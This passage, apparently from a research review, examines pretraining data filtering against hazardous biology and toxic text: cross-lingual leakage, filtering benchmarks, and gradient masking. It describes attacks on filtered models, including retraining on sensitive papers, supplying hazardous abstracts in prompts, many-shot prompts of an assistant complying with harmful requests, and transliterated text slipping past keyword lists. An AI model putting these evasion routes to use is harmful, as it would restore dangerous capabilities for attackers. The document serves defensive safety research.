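Models trained on these corpora performed better in languages they had seen more of. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, the correlation between the amount of text in a language and performance in it ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the task. The tasks were predicting text and labelling parts of speech, which require knowledge of a language but few facts about the world.

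In larger corpora, even a small share of mixed-language text can contain many translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Nobody had deliberately added translations to its multilingual corpus, but 1.4 percent of the training passages mixed English with another language, and the researchers extracted more than 30 million translated sentence pairs. When a version with 1 billion weights was trained without these mixed passages, its scores for translating into English fell by 7.4 BLEU points. A version with 8 billion weights lost only 2 to 3 points in several tests, so the larger model depended less on ready-made translations.

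### Planting invented facts in two languages

To measure whether a model can use facts across languages, researchers need to know how often each fact appears in its training data in each language. They can't count this reliably in a web corpus, so Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in every language, imitating blog posts, advertisements, forum replies and other everyday writing.

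The researchers then trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and either Arabic or Russian, with the invented texts mixed in. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. For example, one group appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language.

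A regression separated the effects of the two languages. For questions in language A, it fits the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

where β_A is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question and β_B the accuracy gained per exposure in the other language. Their ratio is the exposure equivalence, here for a second language instead of an altered copy:

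exposure equivalence of B for A = 100% × β_B ÷ β_A

A score of 100 percent would mean that training on a fact in Arabic helps the model answer an English question about it as much as training on it in English does. Dividing by β_A corrects for the fact that a better model learns more from every exposure, which would otherwise look like better transfer.

In the English and Arabic model with 360 million weights, β_A for English questions was 0.00049 and β_B was about 0.000003. By this estimate, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The ratio of β_B to β_A is 0.64 percent, and averaging it with the ratio for Arabic questions gives the 0.9 percent in the table.

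| Languages | Weights in the model | Exposure equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |

Facts barely transferred between languages in any of these models, even though the second language helped in other ways. The smaller model, for example, predicted English text slightly better when trained on both the English and Arabic halves of the corpus than when trained on the English half alone.

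The percentages are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the 0.9 percent figure runs from −5.5 to 7.4 percent, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each model only once. They advise against interpreting differences of a few points, so the rise to 5.9 percent is weak evidence that larger models share more between languages.

A straight line also fits the data imperfectly, because accuracy rises quickly over the first 300 exposures and levels off near 1,000. The line fitted to English questions predicts 49 percent accuracy on facts the model never read, but an English-only model scored about 34 percent on such facts. Gaber and colleagues also tried a logarithmic curve, which fitted better. It gave transfer estimates of 0.15 percent for the smaller English and Arabic model and 0.09 percent for the larger one, so the larger model no longer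 had an advantage. They prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its estimate of transfer harder to trust. By both methods, an Arabic exposure is worth far less than an English one.

### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these could block transfer. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in token numbers. If "bread" was token 500 in the first copy, its number in the second was higher than any in the first vocabulary. The models received no indication that the two tokens meant the same thing.

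Exposure equivalence was −2.6 percent in the model with 360 million weights and −1.5 percent in the one with 7 billion. The researchers attribute small negative values to noise and treat them as zero. The models had learned the same language twice without connecting the two copies. The token embeddings formed similar patterns in both copies, but the two tokens for the same word were no closer, or barely closer, than chance would predict.

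The researchers then gradually reconnected the copies, either by making matching tokens share part of their embeddings or by using the same tokens for some words in both.

| What the two copies of English share | Exposure equivalence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.6% |
| 20% of every embedding | 8.6% |
| 50% of every embedding | 82.7% |
| 90% of every embedding | 95.8% |
| The 0.5% most frequent tokens, 29% of the text | 43.1% |
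| The 2% most frequent tokens, 50% of the text | 59.9% |
| 64% of tokens, 96% of the text | 89.0% |

Sharing half of every embedding restored most of the transfer, and so did sharing a fairly small number of whole tokens, provided they were common. When the researchers shared 8 percent of the vocabulary, equivalence was 66.9 percent if those tokens made up 69 percent of the text and 51.7 percent if they made up 47 percent.

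But separate tokens explain only part of the gap between real languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word with the same meaning, keeping the Arabic word order, so that both languages used English tokens. Exposure equivalence rose to 12.6 percent, still far from 100. Doing the same with Russian gave 23.3 percent. Some of the remaining gap may come from grammar and some from the word-by-word dictionary, which ignores context and adds numbers to English words that translate several Arabic ones.

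Sharing tokens but not meanings didn't help. Equivalence was −0.3 percent with Arabic spelled in Latin letters and 3.0 percent with a shuffled dictionary. A transliterated page can therefore escape a keyword list in either language but teach the model little that it can use in English.

### What mixed-language pages contribute

Other studies seem to show much stronger connections between languages. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Zhijun Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese tokens. About 0.4 percent of the English documents contained Chinese, while about half of the Chinese documents contained English, often in names such as "Microsoft".

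They trained a second model after replacing all the mixed documents with documents in one language. For a control model, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents instead. Without mixed documents, perplexity on Chinese text rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Perplexity is another measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 40 tokens. A score for how similarly the model represents Chinese sentences and their English translations fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

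Mixed documents may not explain the whole difference. Replacing half of the Chinese documents could also have changed which subjects the Chinese data covered, because pages about technology or foreign companies are especially likely to contain English. The perplexity test used Wikipedia, which covers many such subjects. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because it replaced only unmixed documents.

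In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a narrower effect. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English and an equal amount of French, German or Spanish, then repeated the training without the roughly 2 percent of documents that mixed languages. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those with code-switching raised it to 12.4. Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding hardly changed.

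The two experiments removed very different shares of the smaller language's text, which may explain why the damage was wider in Chinese. Shao and colleagues also used far more balanced corpora and languages that share the Latin alphabet, so their models had other ways to connect the languages. They also counted any related text in two languages as code-switching, unless it was a translation.

Two studies from 2026 tested artificial code-switching in small models trained on about 100 million words. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, used a language model to translate some words and sentences in English, Dutch and Chinese documents. They gave the trained models a sentence and checked whether its representation was closer to that of its translation than to those of the other 996 candidates. For English and Chinese, the translation was closest 61.4 percent of the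 time in models trained on the mixed text, against 5.5 percent in models trained on the originals. Inserting random foreign words didn't produce this improvement.

In contrast, Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, replaced about a tenth of the words with dictionary translations. This brought English and Dutch representations closer together, but in the English and Chinese models it lowered scores on Chinese language tests by about 4 points before fine-tuning. How the mixed text was made may explain some of the difference. A language model can choose a translation that fits the sentence, while a dictionary swap may insert the wrong sense or disrupt the grammar, particularly between distant languages.

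### Why similar representations don't guarantee shared facts

These results are compatible with those of Gaber and colleagues because the two sets of results measure different things. A model can represent "a spice made from celery" and its Arabic translation similarly, since it has read those words in many contexts. The fact about Arqous links a new name to celery. If the model learned that link only from Arabic text, the link may depend on the tokens of the Arabic name, which differ from those in an English question.

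The studies of mixed text mostly didn't test for such links. Shao and colleagues used two tests with questions in one language about a passage in another, but the passage contained the answer, so the tests didn't measure recall of facts from training. Rooryck and colleagues tested factual knowledge with BMLAMA. Models trained on mixed text first and ordinary documents last averaged 20.3 percent, and models trained on the unmixed originals in the same order averaged 21.1 percent. The difference is well within the variation between training runs, so the much better matching of sentences brought no detectable gain in factual knowledge. Zhijun Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on two Chinese benchmarks fell from 37.9 to 32.8 percent without mixed documents. One benchmark consists of school science questions, so some of the drop could be due to facts no longer carrying over from English,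 but weaker Chinese would also lower the scores.

Gaber and colleagues tested code-switching on their planted facts by replacing random words in English and Arabic documents with dictionary translations. They varied how many documents they changed and how many words they replaced in each. The best of nine combinations reached an exposure equivalence of 2.2 percent, and the results showed no clear trend. Adding a training objective that pulled together the representations of matching English and Arabic passages gave at most 2.5 percent.

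They kept the texts about invented facts out of both procedures because they assumed a developer would have mixed or matching text for only part of a corpus. The result therefore applies to facts that appear in one language at a time. A model could learn the connection directly from a page that names Arqous in both scripts and explains it in both languages.

Code-switching can sometimes help a model share facts between languages. When Gaber and colleagues mixed the two copies of English in 60 percent of documents, equivalence rose to 71.8 percent and matching tokens moved close together. Every word in one copy had an exact counterpart in the other, with the same meaning and grammar. Arabic and English don't match this closely, and code-switching that is more natural than random word swaps might work better for them.

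### What this implies for text that an English filter misses

The results for the planted facts suggest that if a hazardous page in Arabic passes an English keyword filter, the model may be able to answer questions about it in Arabic but not in English. Gaber and colleagues found strong learning within each language, so low transfer doesn't mean that the model failed to learn the fact. A developer who tests a filtered model only in English could miss this knowledge, and should also test in the other languages of the corpus.

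Users could then translate an Arabic answer themselves or ask a model to do it. If the model translates poorly, some details might be lost. Shao and colleagues examined 100 German translations from a model trained without mixed documents and found that they usually kept the main point but lost details of time, manner and degree. One dropped "immediately" from a sentence about paying a grant, and another changed "kids" to "family". Such errors could make technical instructions useless, but a user with a good translation system would avoid most of them.

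The figures for Arabic and Russian may underestimate transfer to English from scientific text in other languages. Gaber and colleagues spelled the invented names in each language's own script so that the names shared no tokens, whereas a Spanish or French paper shares an alphabet and many technical terms with English. Gaber and colleagues cite studies of finished models by Ifergan and colleagues (2025) and Bandarkar and colleagues (2026), which found that a shared script was the main predictor of whether knowledge crossed between languages. Transfer to English is therefore probably higher from Spanish than from Arabic, though these experiments don't show by how much.

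Scattered English words in a foreign page may add little. In another test, Gaber and colleagues replaced only the Arabic words with a direct one-token match in English, about a third of the running text, and equivalence was 1.6 percent.

The second implication, also an inference, is that misspelled English should transfer much better than foreign text, because a page with errors only in its technical terms still shares most of its tokens with plain English. The closest comparison in the experiment with two copies of English is the row where shared tokens made up 96 percent of the text. Equivalence there was 89.0 percent, and the unshared tokens were mostly rare, as technical terms are.

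That figure is probably too high for misspellings. The second copy of English always used the same replacement for a given token, and the model trained on billions of tokens of it, so it had many chances to learn each replacement's meaning. A misspelling such as "sourduogh" might appear only a few times. The tokenizer may also have split the invented names into common fragments that both copies shared, while it splits a misspelled term into unfamiliar ones. But the correctly spelled words around a misspelling still give the model more clues than an Arabic page does.

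## What filtering experiments found in trained models

A direct way to test a filter is to train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one, then ask both the same questions. Such experiments show that filtering can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge, although the tests of that knowledge are imperfect. Results for toxic text are mixed, and in some cases filtering made models harder to correct afterwards.

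### The *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, in two stages. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of web pages. The second used 50 billion tokens that included many scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions with answers. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers applied either the keyword list alone or the list followed by the classifier, and tried every combination across the two stages.

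The researchers tested the models on proxy knowledge, harmless knowledge close to a dangerous subject. The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 questions about biology and laboratory methods, each with four possible answers. The table shows results on two stricter versions of this test. In the multiple-choice version, the model is given all four answers together, while in the other it rates each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both.

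The last four columns are general tests. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, PIQA tests physical common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday situation continues.

| Filter in main stage / final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
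|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| List / list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| List / list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| List and classifier / list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

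The keyword list alone lowered the multiple-choice score by 7.6 points and brought the separate-answer score down to chance. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, so each score has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±3 points. The choice of test questions could explain the differences among the four filtered models, but not a drop as large as 7.6 points. The documents that the classifier restored in the final stage did not clearly raise proxy knowledge, so most of them were probably harmless, although a test of this size could miss a small effect.

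Filtering with the keyword list alone in both stages lowered the score on MMLU, a general benchmark, by 1.7 points. The drop was only 0.1 points when a classifier checked the text it flagged in the final stage, possibly because this restored harmless scientific text.

These models have less knowledge than other open models of similar size, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they scored above 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scored 64.6 percent on the stricter multiple-choice version. The experiment can't show how well the same filter would work in a model trained on many times more text.

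### Flaws in the biology test

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, which is higher than the keyword-filtered model's 39.9 percent and not far below the unfiltered model's 52.8 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with such shortcuts by giving three larger models the four answer choices without the question. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. The stricter multiple-choice version leaves out those 405 questions.

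This correction is only partial. The first model's 54.7 percent corresponds to 696 right answers, so it also guessed 291 of the remaining 868 questions correctly, or 33.5 percent. The same calculation gives 28.7 and 26.8 percent for the other two. The best of these models, which were not given the questions, scores within two points of the filtered model, which was.

But a model that knows some biology can sometimes guess correctly by recognising the only true statement among the four, without relying on how the answers are worded. On the 405 excluded questions, keyword filtering lowered the score from 73.3 to 49.1 percent, a much bigger drop than on the others. If the unfiltered model had answered them from length and style alone, removing biology documents should have made little difference. Excluding these questions therefore probably removed some real evidence of knowledge as well as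 the effect of shortcuts.

The separate-answer version stops the model from comparing options. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and counts the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

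The version with separate answers seems less open to shortcuts but also less sensitive to knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on multiple choice, yet scored 36.2 percent on this version, about the same as the unfiltered model. The filtered models' chance-level scores therefore don't prove that they lack all knowledge of the subject.

Filtering may also have removed examples of multiple-choice questions, which could lower the filtered models' scores by making them worse at the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

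### What the remaining ten points might be

The keyword-filtered model still scored ten points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin could come from hazardous documents the keyword list missed, since nobody measured the list's recall on ordinary web pages. The model could also have worked out some answers from general biology, which the filter was meant to keep, or exploited the remaining shortcuts in the test. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

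Several results suggest that shortcuts account for at least part of the score. The model's advantage over chance disappeared when it had to rate each answer separately. The advantage grew when O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the model's internal activity on 32 other questions, but only when all four answers were visible. A model can learn to choose between options from so few questions more easily than it can learn biology.

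In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with false information and added the results to the final training stage, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Instead, scores on the biology tests often went up. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. However, the rewriting may have left some true statements in place.

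One check that would take little compute is to give the filtered model the answer choices without the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the three larger models. If it scored near 35 percent, it could have earned all ten points above 25 percent without understanding the questions. If its score fell to 25 percent, shortcuts in the answers alone could not explain its original result. To tell whether the model learned from documents the filter missed or inferred the answers from other text, a developer would then have to find and remove more of the missed documents and train the model again.

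### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text that had passed their fine-tuned classifier. They started from a larger pool for the filtered model so that both models had the same number of training examples. This avoids a weakness of *Deep Ignorance*, which trained its filtered models on some text more than once.

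They tested hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP, the wider collection that includes WMDP-Bio. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The reduction looks small because random guessing already scores 25 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore compare how far each model is above chance:

relative reduction = 1 − (filtered score − 25) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25)

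This gives 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7, or 33 percent. By the same formula, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the multiple-choice score by 42 percent, and it lowered the separate-answer score to chance. The two groups used different corpora, questions and models, so these figures don't show that the keyword list was the better filter.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology at this threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, with small gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

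Even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the test had little room to show a large effect. The post describes the models as "medium" in size without giving a number. It also doesn't mention any correction for shortcuts, but both models scored well below what always picking the longest answer would achieve on the biology questions, so they can't have relied on that shortcut much. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported the main result for one that balanced safety and usefulness well, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

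### Retraining a filtered model

A filter offers little protection for an open-weight model if an attacker can quickly restore the missing knowledge with further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training on the 24,453 sensitive papers, which include sources for the test questions. They made two passes through the papers, totaling about 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps, in 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

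Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, trains a small set of additional weights to scramble the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text, while leaving its activity on harmless text alone. The filtered models resisted retraining for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but the same training didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

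The attack used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether this slow relearning shows that the knowledge is missing. They point out that rewriting a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing any of its answers.

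Their method uses the attention layers, where the model multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every product the same. In a toy model with a single query weight q and key weight k, the output depends only on q × k:

(αq) × (k ÷ α) = q × k

A training step changes the query weight in proportion to the size of the key weight, and vice versa. After the rescaling, the query weight is α times larger but its step is α times smaller, so relative to its size it changes α² times more slowly. The key weight changes α² times faster relative to its size. With α = 8, both factors are 64.

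Rosati and colleagues applied this to the unfiltered and keyword-filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and retrained each for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. They measured accuracy on the training examples and on held-out examples. The table gives the median number of steps and the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | α | Steps to 60% accuracy in training | Final training accuracy | Final held-back accuracy |
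|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that slow relearning doesn't prove a model lacks the knowledge. This model was trained on all the hazardous text, and rescaling didn't change its answers before retraining. Yet it relearned more slowly than the filtered model and ended with lower accuracy on the held-back questions.

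Rosati and colleagues' results don't fully support their further conclusion that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to retraining. The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training examples but remained six points behind on the held-back questions, which are a better test of what it learned. That gap is uncertain because it comes from three runs that varied a good deal. The researchers also compared a sped-up filtered model with the original unfiltered model, though an attacker could try to speed up both.

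The attack was short and used plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, so rescaling might have a different effect with other methods. Rosati and colleagues describe their finding as a limit on guarantees rather than on the usefulness of filtering. The finding also doesn't affect the original test scores, because rescaling doesn't change a model's answers before retraining.

*DETER* measured resistance differently and found much less of it. It removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 percent of the corpus, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights on the rest. It then retrained these models on medical papers and counted how many tokens of retraining each needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

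The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up, roughly the length of a novel. That many tokens of medical papers can't contain much of the medical information in a fifth of a web corpus. The model probably caught up mainly by adapting to the papers' vocabulary and style, which improves prediction without teaching many facts. This may explain most of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had to answer questions. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

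*DETER* then combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01 percent of its pretraining data. Predictions became slightly worse on ordinary text and somewhat worse on biology questions.

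*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that later training could also undo filtering at relatively low cost in models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. It recommends additional safeguards, such as controls on access to models and data.

### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of the sensitive papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

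Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so it covers a weakness of filtering. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection across the attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without the model's help. A model might still save them time or explain a difficult passage. The same ability could be useful in models that run on a company's own servers, because the company could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

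### Removing toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) was an early large comparison of 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. For the toxicity tests, the team filtered web text with Perspective at several thresholds. Models trained on more strictly filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity.

Stricter filtering also lowered average performance on question answering, by 2.7 percent at the strictest threshold, which kept 61 percent of the data. Having less text may explain some of the loss but not all of it, because a quality filter that kept only 46 percent of the data raised the average by 0.7 percent. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from a reversed filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

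The mix of sources also affected how much toxic text models produced. Removing books, which made up 7 percent of another corpus, lowered the researchers' measure of toxic output by 6.2 percent, while removing Wikipedia, which made up 2 percent, raised it by 4.2 percent. Novels contain strong language, and Wikipedia is mostly neutral in tone.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic text in the training data might make a model easier to correct. They trained models of about a billion weights on C4, then repeated the training with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, making up as much as 25 percent of the text. They applied several corrections to each model and used Perspective to score its output from 0 to 100.

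| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. Each correction method made it the less toxic of the two, though only slightly with two of the methods. Steering had the largest effect. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from that direction as the model generates text.

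Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes its representation of toxicity with those of unrelated subjects, so a correction either misses the toxicity or damages something else. They think more examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity did detect toxic text slightly better after training on 4chan. But the strongest steering made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

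For most corrections, the benefit peaked at around 10 percent toxic text, far more than a filter would normally miss. The C4-only model's training data was not perfectly clean either. The experiment therefore suggests that exposure to toxic text can help a model recognise what to avoid, but it doesn't show that the few toxic pages a filter misses are beneficial.

*Safety Pretraining* measured how often models with 1.7 billion weights complied with harmful requests. Before this test, the researchers taught each model to refuse such requests and then trained it on school mathematics, because even harmless later training tends to weaken refusals.

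| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus unsafe ones rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing all but the safest documents made the model slightly less safe, while adding new text made it considerably safer. The researchers think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their filter also removed documents with only mild problems, so the result may not apply to a filter that targets a narrow category.

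O'Brien and colleagues retested a filtered and an unfiltered model from *Safety Pretraining* with their own attacks. When retrained on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model and its variants were on average only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model. They were much more vulnerable than the unfiltered model to prompts that included several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

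### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can robustly suppress precise knowledge but not "propensities", their word for general tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. The toxicity results don't fit the simplest form of this hypothesis, because filtering reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' models, and Li and colleagues' models were less toxic when trained on less toxic text. The results support a narrower version, in which filtering can weaken a tendency, but the effect doesn't reliably survive further training or deliberate attempts to elicit the behavior, and filtering can make later corrections less effective.

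For knowledge, the fall in test scores fits the hypothesis, but the evidence on durability is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review whose authors include O'Brien and Casper, concludes that filtering entire fields of science or engineering can give durable protection, but that filtering for tendencies or niche scientific topics doesn't. Niche topics also consist of precise facts, so durability can't depend only on whether the filter targets knowledge or tendencies.

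The breadth of the filter may also matter. If a developer removes one narrow topic, the model still learns the related science, which could help it work out the missing facts or relearn them quickly. The review lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that passes a filter.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on collections from which a safety filter had removed every image it flagged, and the models still produced some unsafe images. The paper repeated the experiment with stricter and different definitions of "safe", but the problem remained, so images the first filter missed can't explain it. The models may have combined elements they learned from harmless pictures. Text models could do something similar with tone, since an insult needs only ordinary words.

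*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities and propensities. But this claim covers every way of shaping the data, and the best results in *Safety Pretraining* came from adding text. The claim is therefore compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' conclusions about filters.

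Studies of filtering's effects on knowledge and on tendencies are hard to compare because they used different corpora, model sizes and attacks. The biology studies counted correct answers, while the toxicity studies scored the tone of a model's writing or how readily it complied with requests. A better test would remove hazardous facts from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, train models of the same size on each, and apply the same retraining and prompting to both. The two filters would also need to remove similar shares of text, since removing a whole field changes a model more than removing a few pages.

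## How much missed text is enough to teach a model

Most experiments in the previous section compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one without controlling how much target text the filter missed. A few research groups have varied the filter's errors directly, using Spanish, medicine or unsafe images as the target. They found that missing as little as 1 percent of the target material can noticeably weaken a filter. But their target material was far more common than hazardous biology is on the web, and none of it was obfuscated.

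### Missing 1 percent of the Spanish

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. They used a language model to translate the English stories (466 million tokens) into Spanish (718 million tokens). They therefore knew the language of every story and could set the miss rate exactly. They left a random share of the Spanish in the training text, removed the rest, and measured how well a model with 64 million weights predicted new Spanish stories.

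The model's Spanish improved quickly as the miss rate rose from zero. At a miss rate of 1 percent, it already predicted Spanish better than a model trained only on English.

That 1 percent of the Spanish text came to about 7.2 million tokens, or 1.5 percent of the model's training text, because Spanish made up more than half of the unfiltered text. The sensitive biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues collected contain roughly 150 million tokens. If a filter missed 1 percent of those in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the missed text would make up 0.0003 percent of the training text, 5,000 times less than the Spanish share.

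A model can also learn a language from a small sample more easily than it can learn a set of separate facts. Any Spanish story teaches common words and grammar that help with every other story, but a page on one laboratory method may teach little about another method. A 1 percent miss rate could therefore matter less for hazardous facts than for Spanish, unless the missed pages contain the most important facts.

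### Converting loss into an equivalent number of tokens

Loss is hard to interpret on its own, because the same reduction takes far more text once a model is already good. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. For any other model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Dividing by the amount of missed Spanish gives a ratio:

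equivalent share = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss ÷ Spanish tokens missed

They call this ratio "leakage", though the word more often refers to the missed text itself. For plain filtering the ratio is 1 by definition, because the model learns from the missed text as it would from any other text. The ratio can fall below 1 only if the training method limits what the model learns from the missed text.

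Shilov and colleagues used selective gradient masking to do this. A gradient is the calculated change to each weight that would improve the model's prediction of a text. They reserved a small part of the model for Spanish, including one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, and controlled which weights each kind of text could change.

| Training text | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Labelled as Spanish | Changes only the reserved weights |
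| Labelled as English | Changes only the other weights, with the reserved ones switched off |
| Unlabelled, including missed Spanish | Can change any weight |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted most of the model's Spanish. The Spanish stories that the labelling missed also mostly changed the reserved weights, although they could have taught Spanish to the rest of the model. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from the labelled stories to process Spanish with the reserved weights, so that unlabelled Spanish affects those weights most. Their gradient measurements fit this explanation, although the pattern was much weaker in the other weights.

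With a 20 percent miss rate, the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a ratio of 0.0067. The ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for miss rates up to 40 percent, and fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

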